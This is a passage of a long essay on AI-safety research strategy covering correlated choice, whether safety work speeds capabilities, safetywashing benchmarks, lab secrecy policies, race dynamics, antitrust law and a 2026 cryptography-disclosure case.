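### How alike is alignment researchers' reasoning?

The argument from correlated choice is weaker for alignment researchers than for twins. Suppose there are 300 researchers, and one researcher's decision to hold back is evidence that each of the others is 1 percentage point more likely to do so. That researcher is in effect choosing for about 4 people (1 + 299 × 0.01). At 10 percentage points, the researcher is in effect choosing for about 31. Where effects add up, the correlation multiplies benefits and harms equally, so it doesn't change which choice is better.

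Hofstadter tested his idea by inviting 20 friends and colleagues to play a game like the twins' dilemma for money. He expected most of them to cooperate, but 14 defected and 6 cooperated. Not all the cooperators reasoned as he had hoped. One tossed a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Oesterheld also cites an experiment by Shafir and Tversky on the prisoner's dilemma. In it, 97 per cent of players defected when they knew their partner had defected, 84 per cent when they knew their partner had cooperated, and only 63 per cent when they did not know their partner's choice.

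The second result would make sense if people treat their own cooperation as a sign that a partner will cooperate, since that sign is useless once they know what the partner did. But the standard explanation is that the players were irrational. Oesterheld concludes that most people don't have strong intuitions in daily life that their choices are evidence of what others will choose, so the choices of those who take correlated choice seriously don't correlate strongly with the average person's.

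Alignment researchers resemble each other more than strangers do, since many have similar training and worry about the same disasters. Yet Christiano and Conjecture discussed the same facts about RLHF and reached opposite conclusions. Critics of functional decision theory also say there is no clear test of whether two people are using the same reasoning.

The researcher's motive for holding back also matters. Oesterheld points out that acting solely for a particular reason is no evidence about what people who don't care about that reason will do. If a researcher holds back only because of the argument from correlated choice, that choice is evidence about what others who accept the argument will do, but not about colleagues who have never heard of it or think it absurd. If 30 of the 300 accept it, the researcher is choosing for 30 people at most.

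Knowing what others have already done weakens the argument further. In one of Oesterheld's stories, a player who has decided to cooperate learns from a postal worker that 18 of the other 19 players will almost certainly defect. The player's own choice is then no longer useful evidence about theirs. Alignment researchers often know which methods others have published and which companies have gone ahead. Some decision theorists answer that people should still follow the policy they would have committed to before learning what others did. If the others had known about and matched that commitment, it might have prevented the harm. But once two of the ten groups have proceeded, a group that holds back gives up 1 unit without preventing any harm.

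### The causal decision theorist's reply

Causal decision theorists accept that twins who cooperate end up richer, but reply that each twin would have gained another $1,000 by defecting, whatever the other did. On this view, the situation rewards an irrational disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it rewards people only for what they choose, and that anyone can choose to cooperate.

No experiment can settle this dispute, because it concerns what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Philosophers disagree about it too. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30 per cent of professional philosophers took the causal side of Newcomb's problem, a closely related puzzle about a reliable predictor, and about 20 per cent took the other side. Support for the causal side was especially strong among specialists in decision theory.

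Causal decision theorists can still give alignment researchers many reasons for restraint. A researcher can publish arguments against a project, set an example, or promise to hold back if others do. These acts may change what other people do, so they matter under any of the theories. Oesterheld adds that causal decision theorists will commit in advance when doing so can influence others. He expects ordinary cooperation of this kind to matter more on Earth than correlated choice, because people usually meet again and can respond to each other.

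This fits alignment research well, since researchers can talk to most of the people whose choices might match their own. Reasoning about correlated choices is most useful when they cannot talk to each other, for example when several teams have secretly found the same method and each must decide whether to use it.

### Who belongs to the group?

A researcher who accepts correlated choice must also decide which policy they are choosing. They can't choose "everyone should hold back except me". Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who reasons that everyone should cooperate except people called Dennis. The other players have no reason to favour Dennis, and each could exempt themselves on the same grounds. Similarly, an alignment researcher may want to exempt "projects that are unusually important for safety". In practice, that policy tells researchers to go ahead whenever they believe their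 own project is unusually important, and many researchers believe that.

A policy that is too broad prevents the safety benefits as well as the acceleration. In the case of the hundred projects, banning them all does no better than allowing them all. Dropping only the projects with the least safety benefit relative to the acceleration they cause would do better than either, provided that researchers can tell which those are.

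Alignment researchers have written little about which policy they are choosing, or for whom. In 2026 Ngo advised assuming that one is choosing for many other people, but this doesn't settle who belongs to that group. In footnotes to his 2025 post about joining Anthropic, Carlsmith asked whether it can be right to work for an organisation that does more harm than good, once one allows for correlations with other people's choices and for the policy one would have chosen if one had known less. He did not work out an answer, but had a reasonably strong intuition that it is right for at least some of the people he knows who do this. He also wrote that parts of the safety community had been too fastidious about accelerating AI, though he saw arguments on both sides.

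Carlsmith's most detailed remark is about whether Anthropic should shut down by itself. He rejected the argument that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma in which Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every competitor to follow, because some competitors say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. Their choices do not depend on reasoning like Anthropic's, so Anthropic's restraint is no evidence that they will hold back. He noted that, under some decision theories, Anthropic might have reason to act on the policy these competitors would adopt if they were wiser, but he found that less natural. He still thought Anthropic might reach a point where it should drop out by itself.

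This is a good objection to the argument from correlated choice, and it is decisive in the case of the ten groups once two are certain to proceed. But it doesn't show that joining those who will proceed anyway is always harmless. Suppose 50 of the 100 projects belong to developers who don't care about safety and will go ahead regardless. If the researchers behind the other 50 hold back, the net gain is 25, and if they join in, it is zero. Here the indifferent developers make restraint more important, because each additional project adds more harm than the last. Alignment researchers therefore need to know whether other developers have already made the harm unavoidable or only brought it closer, and they can ask this without assuming that anyone else reasons as they do.

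## Is a fixed rule safer than weighing each project?

People who weigh the good and harm of each project have to estimate how much it will accelerate AI and how many other projects will go ahead. They can easily get this wrong, and those who want to do the project are likely to err in its favour. A simple rule, such as avoiding any safety research that makes AI more capable, might protect them from these errors. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, defended a rule of this kind in an online exchange with Christiano soon after ChatGPT came out.

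### Hendrycks and Christiano

Hendrycks granted that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) had already made improving that balance the aim of safety research. But he thought that in practice researchers should aim for "minimal general capabilities externalities" rather than decide by estimating the balance for each project.

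He relied on a distinction from moral philosophy. A criterion of rightness is the standard that makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method a person uses to decide. A driver who wants to avoid hurting anyone will probably do better by stopping at every red light than by estimating the danger at each junction, because drivers in a hurry underestimate it.

Hendrycks thought AI researchers were in a similar position. The effects of their work are uncertain, their employers compete, and the rewards for making models more capable are large. This encourages motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what they already want to do. He also wanted a standard that would still work if the field became much larger. He cited InstructGPT as an example of what happens without such a standard, because he thought it had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier and drawn billions of dollars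 into AGI.

Christiano disagreed with the criterion as well as the procedure. Hendrycks had described the goal as a better ratio of safety to capabilities. Christiano compared a project that produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities with one that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, where each unit takes about the same labour. The first has the better ratio, but he preferred the second. He proposed a different measure:

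value = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is the harm from one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety progress. The second project is worth 10 − X, so it is better whenever X is below 9. In the estimate Christiano gave under Conjecture's post, X corresponds to A × C, which is only 0.1 to 1.

Christiano thought Hendrycks's procedure applied deontology where "most of the good arguments for deontology don't apply". Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they have good results. Christiano did not say which arguments he meant. One common argument is that rules against lying or stealing are easy to follow, because people usually know when they have broken them. That hardly applies here, since researchers disagree about what counts as a capability. Another is that people judge badly when they stand to gain, which does apply to many researchers.

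A numerical example shows how bad people's judgment of projects must be before a fixed rule does better. Suppose researchers could run 100 projects, each of which would add 3 units of safety. Seventy have no side effects, 20 cause 1 unit of harm each, and 10 cause h units each, where h is more than 3.

| How researchers decide | Projects they run | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| They weigh each project correctly | 90 | 250 |
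| They avoid all side effects | 70 | 210 |
| They underestimate harm and run everything | 100 | 280 − 10h |

The rule beats biased weighing if h is above 7. But the researchers would run those ten projects only if they thought h was below 3, so they would have to underestimate the harm by more than half. The rule is therefore justified only if there are a few very harmful projects that researchers badly misjudge.

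### What the rule costs

Christiano guesses that avoiding 30 per cent of safety topics would lose at least two to four times as much safety progress as doing 30 per cent less of everything, and his other figures allow a rough check. He estimated that 10 per cent more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by 3 per cent, which implies that progress grows roughly with the number of researchers to the power of 0.3. Suppose the same is true of ten equally important safety topics.

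- If every topic loses 30 per cent of its staff, progress falls to 0.7^0.3, or about 90 per cent of its previous rate.
- If researchers abandon three topics and move to the other seven, it falls to 0.7 × (1/0.7)^0.3, or about 78 per cent.

The loss is 22 per cent instead of 10 per cent, which matches the lower end of Christiano's range. It would be larger if the abandoned topics were unusually promising or necessary for making AI safe.

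The rule gives up 22 per cent of safety progress, which is worthwhile only if the abandoned topics would have done more harm than that progress would have done good. By Christiano's figures, the harm from even all safety research is at most 10 per cent of its benefit, so the rule would do more harm than good. For critics who put the harm ten times higher, the rule could be worthwhile.

Christiano had more sympathy for a narrower rule against building larger models sooner in order to study them. Deliberate acceleration has a larger effect, and less research is lost by waiting, because researchers can do the same studies once such models exist anyway. By contrast, researchers who avoided every topic with side effects would never do the research on those topics. He also thought critics of ChatGPT should object to OpenAI generating publicity for itself, rather than to safety research that made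 the product more usable.

### A higher burden of proof

Conjecture's demand for an overwhelming case for capabilities work falls between a fixed rule and ordinary weighing. Conjecture compared advancing capabilities to stealing, which most people accept is sometimes necessary, but only on much stronger evidence than usual. It wanted people to be just as strict about capabilities work, because they are rewarded for finding arguments in its favour.

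Shah replied that hardly anyone had worked on arguments to persuade alignment researchers to advance capabilities. He could point to a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one short post, while there were far more developed arguments for slowing AI down. He later remembered a few other arguments but didn't change his view. He accepted that the wider world produces many arguments for faster progress, but thought these had little influence on alignment researchers. He said their own incentives mostly favoured caution, and they already believed, unlike most outsiders, that AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

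A commenter who worked at OpenAI felt pulled the other way. They badly wanted to be wrong about the danger and said they spent a lot of willpower resisting wishful thinking. Shah replied that people should find out what incentives others face before telling them how to act.

A higher burden of proof can correct a bias only if the two are about the same size. If researchers overestimate the ratio of benefit to harm by a factor of two, they should require an estimated ratio of two to one. If they already underestimate it, raising the requirement makes their decisions worse. A strict standard therefore makes more sense for someone whose pay depends on a company's next model than for an academic whose colleagues disapprove of capabilities work. Conjecture, however, asked everyone for the same overwhelming case.

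### Can researchers excuse themselves?

Nate Soares distinguished capabilities work by its purpose. In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), he asked people to stop pushing the frontier "directly and purposefully for its own sake". He made an exception for alignment researchers who advance capabilities as a regrettable side effect. He told a reader who asked about this that much alignment research is entangled with capabilities, and that he was not asking people to avoid every action that might advance them.

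Another reader asked what the point was, since everyone likely to read the post would see their own work as the regrettable kind and think the post wasn't about them. Someone replied that many people openly consider faster progress a benefit, and that any of them might come across the post. A third reader agreed that the exception gave people "a handy rationalization", but thought the request would still have some effect. Soares himself expected some people to pass off capabilities work as alignment work.

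The complaint is fair, because a rule about purposes relies on people being honest with themselves, and motivated reasoning can mislead them about their purposes. But the exception doesn't excuse everyone. A person training a larger model to beat a competitor would find it hard to call faster AI progress a side effect.

The boundary is less clear for people further from the research. One job-seeker asked whether they could build web pages for OpenAI, work on infrastructure at a less advanced company, or join a hedge fund that invests in AI. Another commenter advised them to work on applications of existing models and to avoid even web or infrastructure jobs at a company advancing the frontier.

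Even safety testing can have side effects. A commenter suggested that work by ARC Evals, the group now called METR, may have inspired the creators of AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue goals on its own. The commenter thought this made at most a few weeks' difference, because others were already building similar tools.

### Which research would the rule allow?

A rule based on measured effects would rely less on what researchers believe about their own motives. Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, listed research areas where they thought people could avoid capability externalities, under four headings:

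- **Alignment:** for example, making models honest, getting them to act ethically, and discouraging them from gaining more power than they need.
- **Robustness:** making models cope with unusual or hostile inputs.
- **Monitoring:** detecting dangers such as misuse or hidden behaviour.
- **Transparency:** helping people understand how models work.

For each area, Woodside and Hendrycks asked how far general progress in AI would help with the problem, and how far solving the problem would help general progress. They expected work on limiting power-seeking to make models slightly less capable, because it restricts what the models can do. They were more worried about training models on people's preferences for how to do a task, since people prefer smarter models. RLHF would therefore usually fail their test.

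Christiano disputed several items on the list. He argued that unreliability keeps companies from using AI in many applications, so any robustness work that helps practical systems also makes AI products more valuable. Hendrycks answered that making image classifiers harder to fool tends to lower their accuracy on ordinary images.

On honesty, Hendrycks distinguished a model whose statements match its beliefs from one whose statements are true. The second also needs accurate beliefs, so working on it improves capabilities. Christiano replied that confident false statements were a major obstacle to selling AI, and that progress on honesty would have a huge commercial effect.

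They were partly talking about different things. Hendrycks wanted to limit gains in general abilities such as reasoning and planning, which researchers can measure. He thought the commercial effect of safer products was very small by comparison. He also warned that anyone who counted every such effect would have to stop discussing AI risk, because discussing it attracts investment too.

But the harm he attributed to InstructGPT came largely through competition and investment. His rule would have excluded InstructGPT because his list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and following clear instructions, but it would not exclude a safety feature that attracted just as much investment without making a model more capable.

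Hendrycks could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability research. Commenters on *Request* offered Hyena, a design for language models that might let them handle much longer texts. The paper introducing it cites interpretability research, including work by Anthropic, though a citation doesn't show that the research was necessary. One commenter made the stronger argument that interpretability will have to help engineers improve their models if it is ever going to help people build reliable AI. The lack of clear examples may therefore show only that interpretability hasn't been very useful yet.

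### Do safety tests measure capabilities?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace such arguments with measurement. Hendrycks was one of the paper's authors. They defined "safetywashing" as presenting gains in capabilities as progress on safety, and checked which safety tests make this easy:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and put all the scores on a common scale.
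2. They found the weighted combination of tests that varied most from model to model, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

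They counted correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. In this table, a higher safety score always means safer.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
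| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability, but the result depended heavily on the choice of measure. One common measure of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 0.20.

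These results help researchers find problems that making models larger won't solve by itself. They don't show how much a safety project accelerates AI. Ren and colleagues measured whether more capable models are safer, but applying the rule requires knowing whether safety work makes models more capable. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of their findings, describes the ideal as finding training methods that make safety improve along with capability. Such a method would raise the correlation between safety and capability if it succeeded, so a high correlation can't by itself be a reason to avoid a topic.

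A commenter on the summary objected that newer models tend to have both better capabilities and more safety training, which could produce a correlation even if neither caused the other. One author agreed that the correlations do not show causation and could change with new models or safety methods, but defended them as a practical starting point.

Later studies had mixed results. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, which supports Hendrycks's distinction between honesty and truth. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and how safely they behaved as agents.

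*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 tests on 53 models. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with each other, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Part of any such correlation may come from how people build the tests. In one comparison, sharing a format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as measuring the same thing.

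*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which models judge whether recorded actions by AI agents were unsafe. Among the first nine models, the share of harmless recordings that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with its general knowledge. Among all twenty models, the correlation was only 0.16, but it was 0.71 for a score that gave equal weight to harmless and unsafe recordings. A researcher could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether the test tracks general knowledge by choosing a different score or a smaller group of models.

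A commenter on *Request* proposed a more direct method, which is to measure a model's safety and general abilities before and after applying a safety technique. This tests the effect the rule is about, though it still misses commercial effects and ideas that others develop later. Researchers also get the result only after doing the work, so it can help them decide what to publish more than what to study.

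## How can safety organisations decide together?

Measuring a technique's side effects helps a team decide whether to publish it. But another team with a similar result may interpret the measurements differently, and either team can make the technique public on its own. Bostrom and colleagues proposed the principle of conformity for such cases, under which people become less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is to privately demand stronger evidence before acting, as discussed under the unilateralist's curse. The other ways involve the rest of the group.

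### Deliberation and deference

In collective deliberation, the groups share their data and reasons, hoping to reach agreement. Suppose one team has tested a training method on small models and expects a gain of 1 per cent, while another has tried something similar on large models and found a much larger gain. One conversation might change the first team's mind about publishing.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that deliberation takes time, that people may not know who else has had the same idea, and that well-informed people often still disagree. Above all, sharing the information may itself be dangerous. A team that asks ten others whether to publish a method tells them about it in the process. It could describe only the expected effects, or consult one trusted outsider, but the advice becomes less useful as the team reveals less.

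In moral deference, people keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group, an institution or a chosen member ("comply in action, defy in thought"). The simplest example is a rule that the tallest person able to act decides for everyone. With ten agents and an initiative worth −1, this lowers the chance of a harmful act from 82 to 16 per cent, because only one person's error can now cause it. The rule doesn't correct that person's errors, and few people would accept it.

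Bostrom and colleagues suggest three more practical rules:

- **Follow existing institutions.** After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for such risks. This works less well across borders. If every country follows its own law, the most permissive country decides.
- **Hold a majority vote** among those able to act, and accept the result.
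- **Imagine the vote** if nobody can hold one, and act only if most of the others would probably agree.

A group can also create a new procedure. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The suspension held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

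Deciding who should vote is difficult. If only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes people who chose not to develop that ability because they thought the project was harmful. For example, a vote among companies with frontier models would exclude researchers who had refused to help build them. There is also a case for excluding anyone who intends to go ahead regardless of the result.

### Conjecture's and MIRI's secrecy policies

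Safety organisations have mostly dealt with the problem through rules about secrecy. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Conjecture's secrecy policy covers one kind, information that could bring AGI nearer.

Conjecture adopted its *Information Hazard Policy* in July 2022, seven months before its reply to Christiano. Under it, every project is secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only listed groups about a private one. The examples of hazards include code that trains networks faster and the news that Conjecture is interested in a published technique, because that draws attention to the technique. Anyone who intentionally leaks a secret loses their job.

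Anyone can ask to start a project in secret, and the coordinator, who was Conjecture's chief executive Connor Leahy, normally has to agree. Making a project public is much harder. The coordinator and every member must first agree to move it from secret to private. Every member must then agree to publish it, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Christiano was one of the outsiders Conjecture was considering.

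Conjecture explained its reasons in *Internal Infohazard Policy*, a longer version of the policy written for an online forum. If each of 30 employees has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do is 21 per cent. The policy's list of considerations included "Functional Decision Theory. Don't mess it up for everyone."

The policy guards against an optimist publishing alone, but it gives every member a veto. If each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to publish, a team of five will agree 59 per cent of the time and a team of ten only 35 per cent. One commenter noticed that this makes it harder to loosen the restrictions on a secret as more people learn it. Another warned that waiting for outsiders could turn days into months, and worried that Leahy would be the only person who knew every secret and would have nobody to discuss them all with.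 Conjecture expected secrecy to strain employees emotionally, and thought that stressed or isolated employees would be more likely to leak.

Conjecture still had the policy on its website in September 2025. Leahy stopped leading the company in 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone there still applies it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further. It announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

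MIRI worked on basic theory, where it is hard to foresee what an idea will lead to. It compared two possibilities:

- Its results might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates upper and lower bounds for an answer. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing would be safe.
- They might resemble probability theory. Nobody needs to think much about probability to build an image classifier, but the theory was central to the discovery of machine learning.

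It might take years to find out which comparison was right, so MIRI was prepared for very long delays.

MIRI also expected secrecy to speed up its own research. Its researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. If this is right, secrecy can help people do some of the safety research they would otherwise avoid as too risky. The only evidence is the researchers' own impressions.

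MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. It would have more trouble recruiting and assessing researchers, getting useful outside criticism and persuading donors to support its work. Researchers elsewhere would miss ideas they could have built on, and might waste time rediscovering them.

In 2020, MIRI said that the main research its secrecy policy protected had largely failed. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, but it left few outsiders able to spot mistakes or help. In 2024, MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of research, so it now has much less to keep secret.

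### Should researchers publish interpretability work?

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, have never had a common policy. They began to debate one partly because of H3, a language model design that some safety researchers feared had come out of interpretability work. One person who had helped start the debate commented on *Interpretability externalities case study* that H3 should not change anyone's mind much.

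*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* recommended a middle course, in which researchers show risky findings to a few trusted people first and publish safer ones widely. The researchers themselves decide, and ask someone more senior if they are unsure.

In the comments, one reader argued that publishing helps interpretability much more than capabilities in relative terms, because few people work on interpretability and many work on capabilities. Another replied that the two can't be separated, since anyone who understood a network well enough to align it would also know how to improve it.

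A third argument was that interpretability tools improve when thousands of people use them and fix the faults they find. The person who made it would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their models.

Two commenters came close to the argument that small effects add up. One thought that almost no individual substantially affected capabilities but that publishing norms could. The other estimated that such norms might change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10 per cent, or about a year per decade, which is far more than Christiano's estimates imply for all safety research. But the benefits of publishing also add up, and the first commenter still opposed the proposed norms because they would substantially slow interpretability too.

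In practice, researchers have mostly chosen openness. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profits and several universities jointly wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* even urges the opposite of caution, recommending that researchers look for methods that lead clearly from analysing models to improving them.

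Some alignment researchers would prefer a network across organisations, whose members share findings freely but promise not to use them to advance capabilities. This would preserve more criticism and collaboration than keeping everything inside one organisation. But Conjecture's arithmetic about leaks also applies to networks, and members who work for AI companies would find it hard to avoid using what they had learned when working on other projects.

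### Why are competing developers different?

Researchers with a common goal may disagree about whether a paper is dangerous, but they don't mind which of them turns out to be right. Competing developers may have the same disagreement, but each also wants to beat the others.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

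Suppose there are two teams, and the leader's capability is greater by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by choosing slightly less than s − d. Winning this way is worth about s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). It will therefore cut its safety and overtake if

s − d > s × (1 − e), which means s > d/e.

The leader's level of safety can be at most d/e, the lead divided by the enmity, with a cap of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of avoiding disaster is 80 per cent at an enmity of 0.25 but 20 per cent at an enmity of 1.

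Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams could make the race more dangerous by learning about each other's capabilities. If a team knows exactly how far behind it is, it also knows how much safety it would have to give up to win. Competitors who deliberate together can therefore increase the danger if they share news of their progress instead of evidence about the risks.

### A game in which each stops only if the other does

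Carlsmith, in an essay on restraining AI development, argues that the AI race may be a stag hunt (also called an assurance game), in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. People more often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does.

He imagines two countries. If yours alone rushes to build superintelligence, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent. If your rival builds it first, you think the risk is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, the risk is 10 per cent. To complete the example, suppose you value a safe future led by your own side at 1, one led by your rival at 0.6, and a shared one at 0.8. If both sides rush, each is equally likely to build superintelligence first. The table gives the expected value to you.

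| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You rush** | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| **You hold back** | 0.24 | 0.72 |

Your best choice is to do whatever your rival does. If your rival holds back, rushing would get you 0.50 instead of 0.72. On these numbers, holding back is better if you think your rival is more than about 37 per cent likely to hold back too.

More hostility turns this into a prisoner's dilemma. If a safe future led by your rival were worth nothing to you, and a shared one were worth 0.5, holding back together would be worth only 0.45. You would then rush even if you were certain that your rival would not. With Carlsmith's risks, and a shared safe future worth the average of one led by you and one led by your rival, this happens when you value your rival's safe future at less than about 11 per cent of your own.

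Carlsmith warns that the real situation could be worse than either game. A developer who doesn't believe in the risk will rush no matter what others do, and has no reason to want an agreement. But he also thinks that people who assume their opponents will rush can cause them to do so.

A conditional promise helps in the assurance game. If you promise to hold back as long as your rival does, and your rival can check, then your rival is choosing between 0.72 and 0.37, and neither side risks being the only one to stop.

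When many developers are involved, the chance that a pause starts depends heavily on how they word the condition for starting it. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of joining. If all ten must join before the pause starts, the chance is 35 per cent. If eight are enough, the chance is 93 per cent, though any that stay out might still cause a disaster.

### What have developers said about stopping?

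In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first. By contrast, in April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, to allow itself to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But if every developer reserves this right, one careless company can lead all the others to lower their standards.

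More recently, Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised the possibility of slowing down, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Float Global AI Slowdown in Strategy Posts*, a second-hand account from gentic news. The companies reportedly said that a slowdown would need global coordination, by methods that nobody has yet identified. A promise with that condition hardly restricts them at present.

Carlsmith describes two ways for a company to stop without anyone else's agreement. It can use up a lead over its rivals by slowing down until they catch up, or it can drop out of the race and publish safety research that others can use. But a lead may last only a short time, and if the company drops out, those still in the race remain dangerous.

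He is more hopeful about national regulation, because governments exist partly to solve such problems. He would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that its system met clear safety standards. Restraint between countries is harder, because no world government exists to enforce it and creating one might itself be dangerous. But governments do have some leverage, because the computing power that frontier AI needs comes from a very specific supply chain.

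Carlsmith supports serious efforts to make restraint possible, but thinks some versions could do more harm than good. They might concentrate power, help authoritarian countries get ahead or create an overhang.

### What does antitrust law allow?

Companies that want to stop together also have to consider antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal between competitors to limit output is one of the clearest violations. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

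A private agreement between AI companies to delay new models would be legally risky. Even a public offer to stop if rivals also stop could look like an invitation to collude.

Companies have safer options, such as stopping independently or campaigning together for a law that binds them all. Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint safety standards and testing against any harm to competition. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the two companies ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models in the summer of 2025. Such tests need not reveal how either company trains its models.

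Governments can also remove the legal obstacle. Congress could require a pause or exempt one from antitrust law, and the Defense Production Act already protects some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. Agreements between research groups to delay a few papers are less likely to raise antitrust problems, because they hardly affect prices or output.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

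Anthropic and OpenAI recently had to decide what to do with dangerous knowledge that both had. In a joint statement in December 2026, they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They will not publish their methods, according to Constantin in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). Ma reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026) that they have also restricted access to the research.

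Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The government's part is in dispute. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The NSA has since denied that it was slowing AI, as Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

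Either company could have published alone, so the principle of conformity applied. Consulting the government also avoided the worst problem with deliberation, because the companies could explain the danger without telling the public. However, outsiders cannot judge whether the companies and the government chose well.

Secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and they wrote in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". By announcing that weaknesses exist, they also told others that a search could succeed, but people who run vulnerable systems needed the warning.

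Restraint was easier here than it would be for a better way to train AI. Replacement cryptography without these weaknesses already exists, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to it by the first half of 2027. Once everyone has moved, publishing the attacks will do much less harm. No similar repair would make it safe to publish a training method. Keeping an attack secret also doesn't require either company to give up a better product.

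### How can joint decisions go wrong?

A group corrects individual errors only if its members make different ones. An initiative worth −1 that needs support from at least six of ten agents passes only 0.2 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. If half the variance in their errors is shared, because they read the same forecasts or trust the same senior people, it passes about 8 per cent of the time.

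Secrecy makes shared errors harder to find. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* describes this problem in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Its members struggle to compare the risks of engineered pandemics and AI because describing a concrete scenario may itself be hazardous. One person quoted there says that deference to senior people also makes it difficult to advise on policy. Alignment researchers who ask a few respected colleagues whether to publish could face the same problems.

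Some rules also give too much power to the most cautious member. One proposed norm would have stopped alignment researchers from passing on a colleague's findings if anyone else's views implied the findings were dangerous. A critic asked why someone with no connection to the work should be able to block it. With enough people involved, somebody will object to almost everything. A majority vote avoids this, but it takes longer and more people learn the secret.

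The hardest problem is that a group's decision does not bind outsiders. If five of the ten agents decide by majority vote and the other five act on their own estimates, somebody still undertakes the harmful initiative 59 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without the vote.

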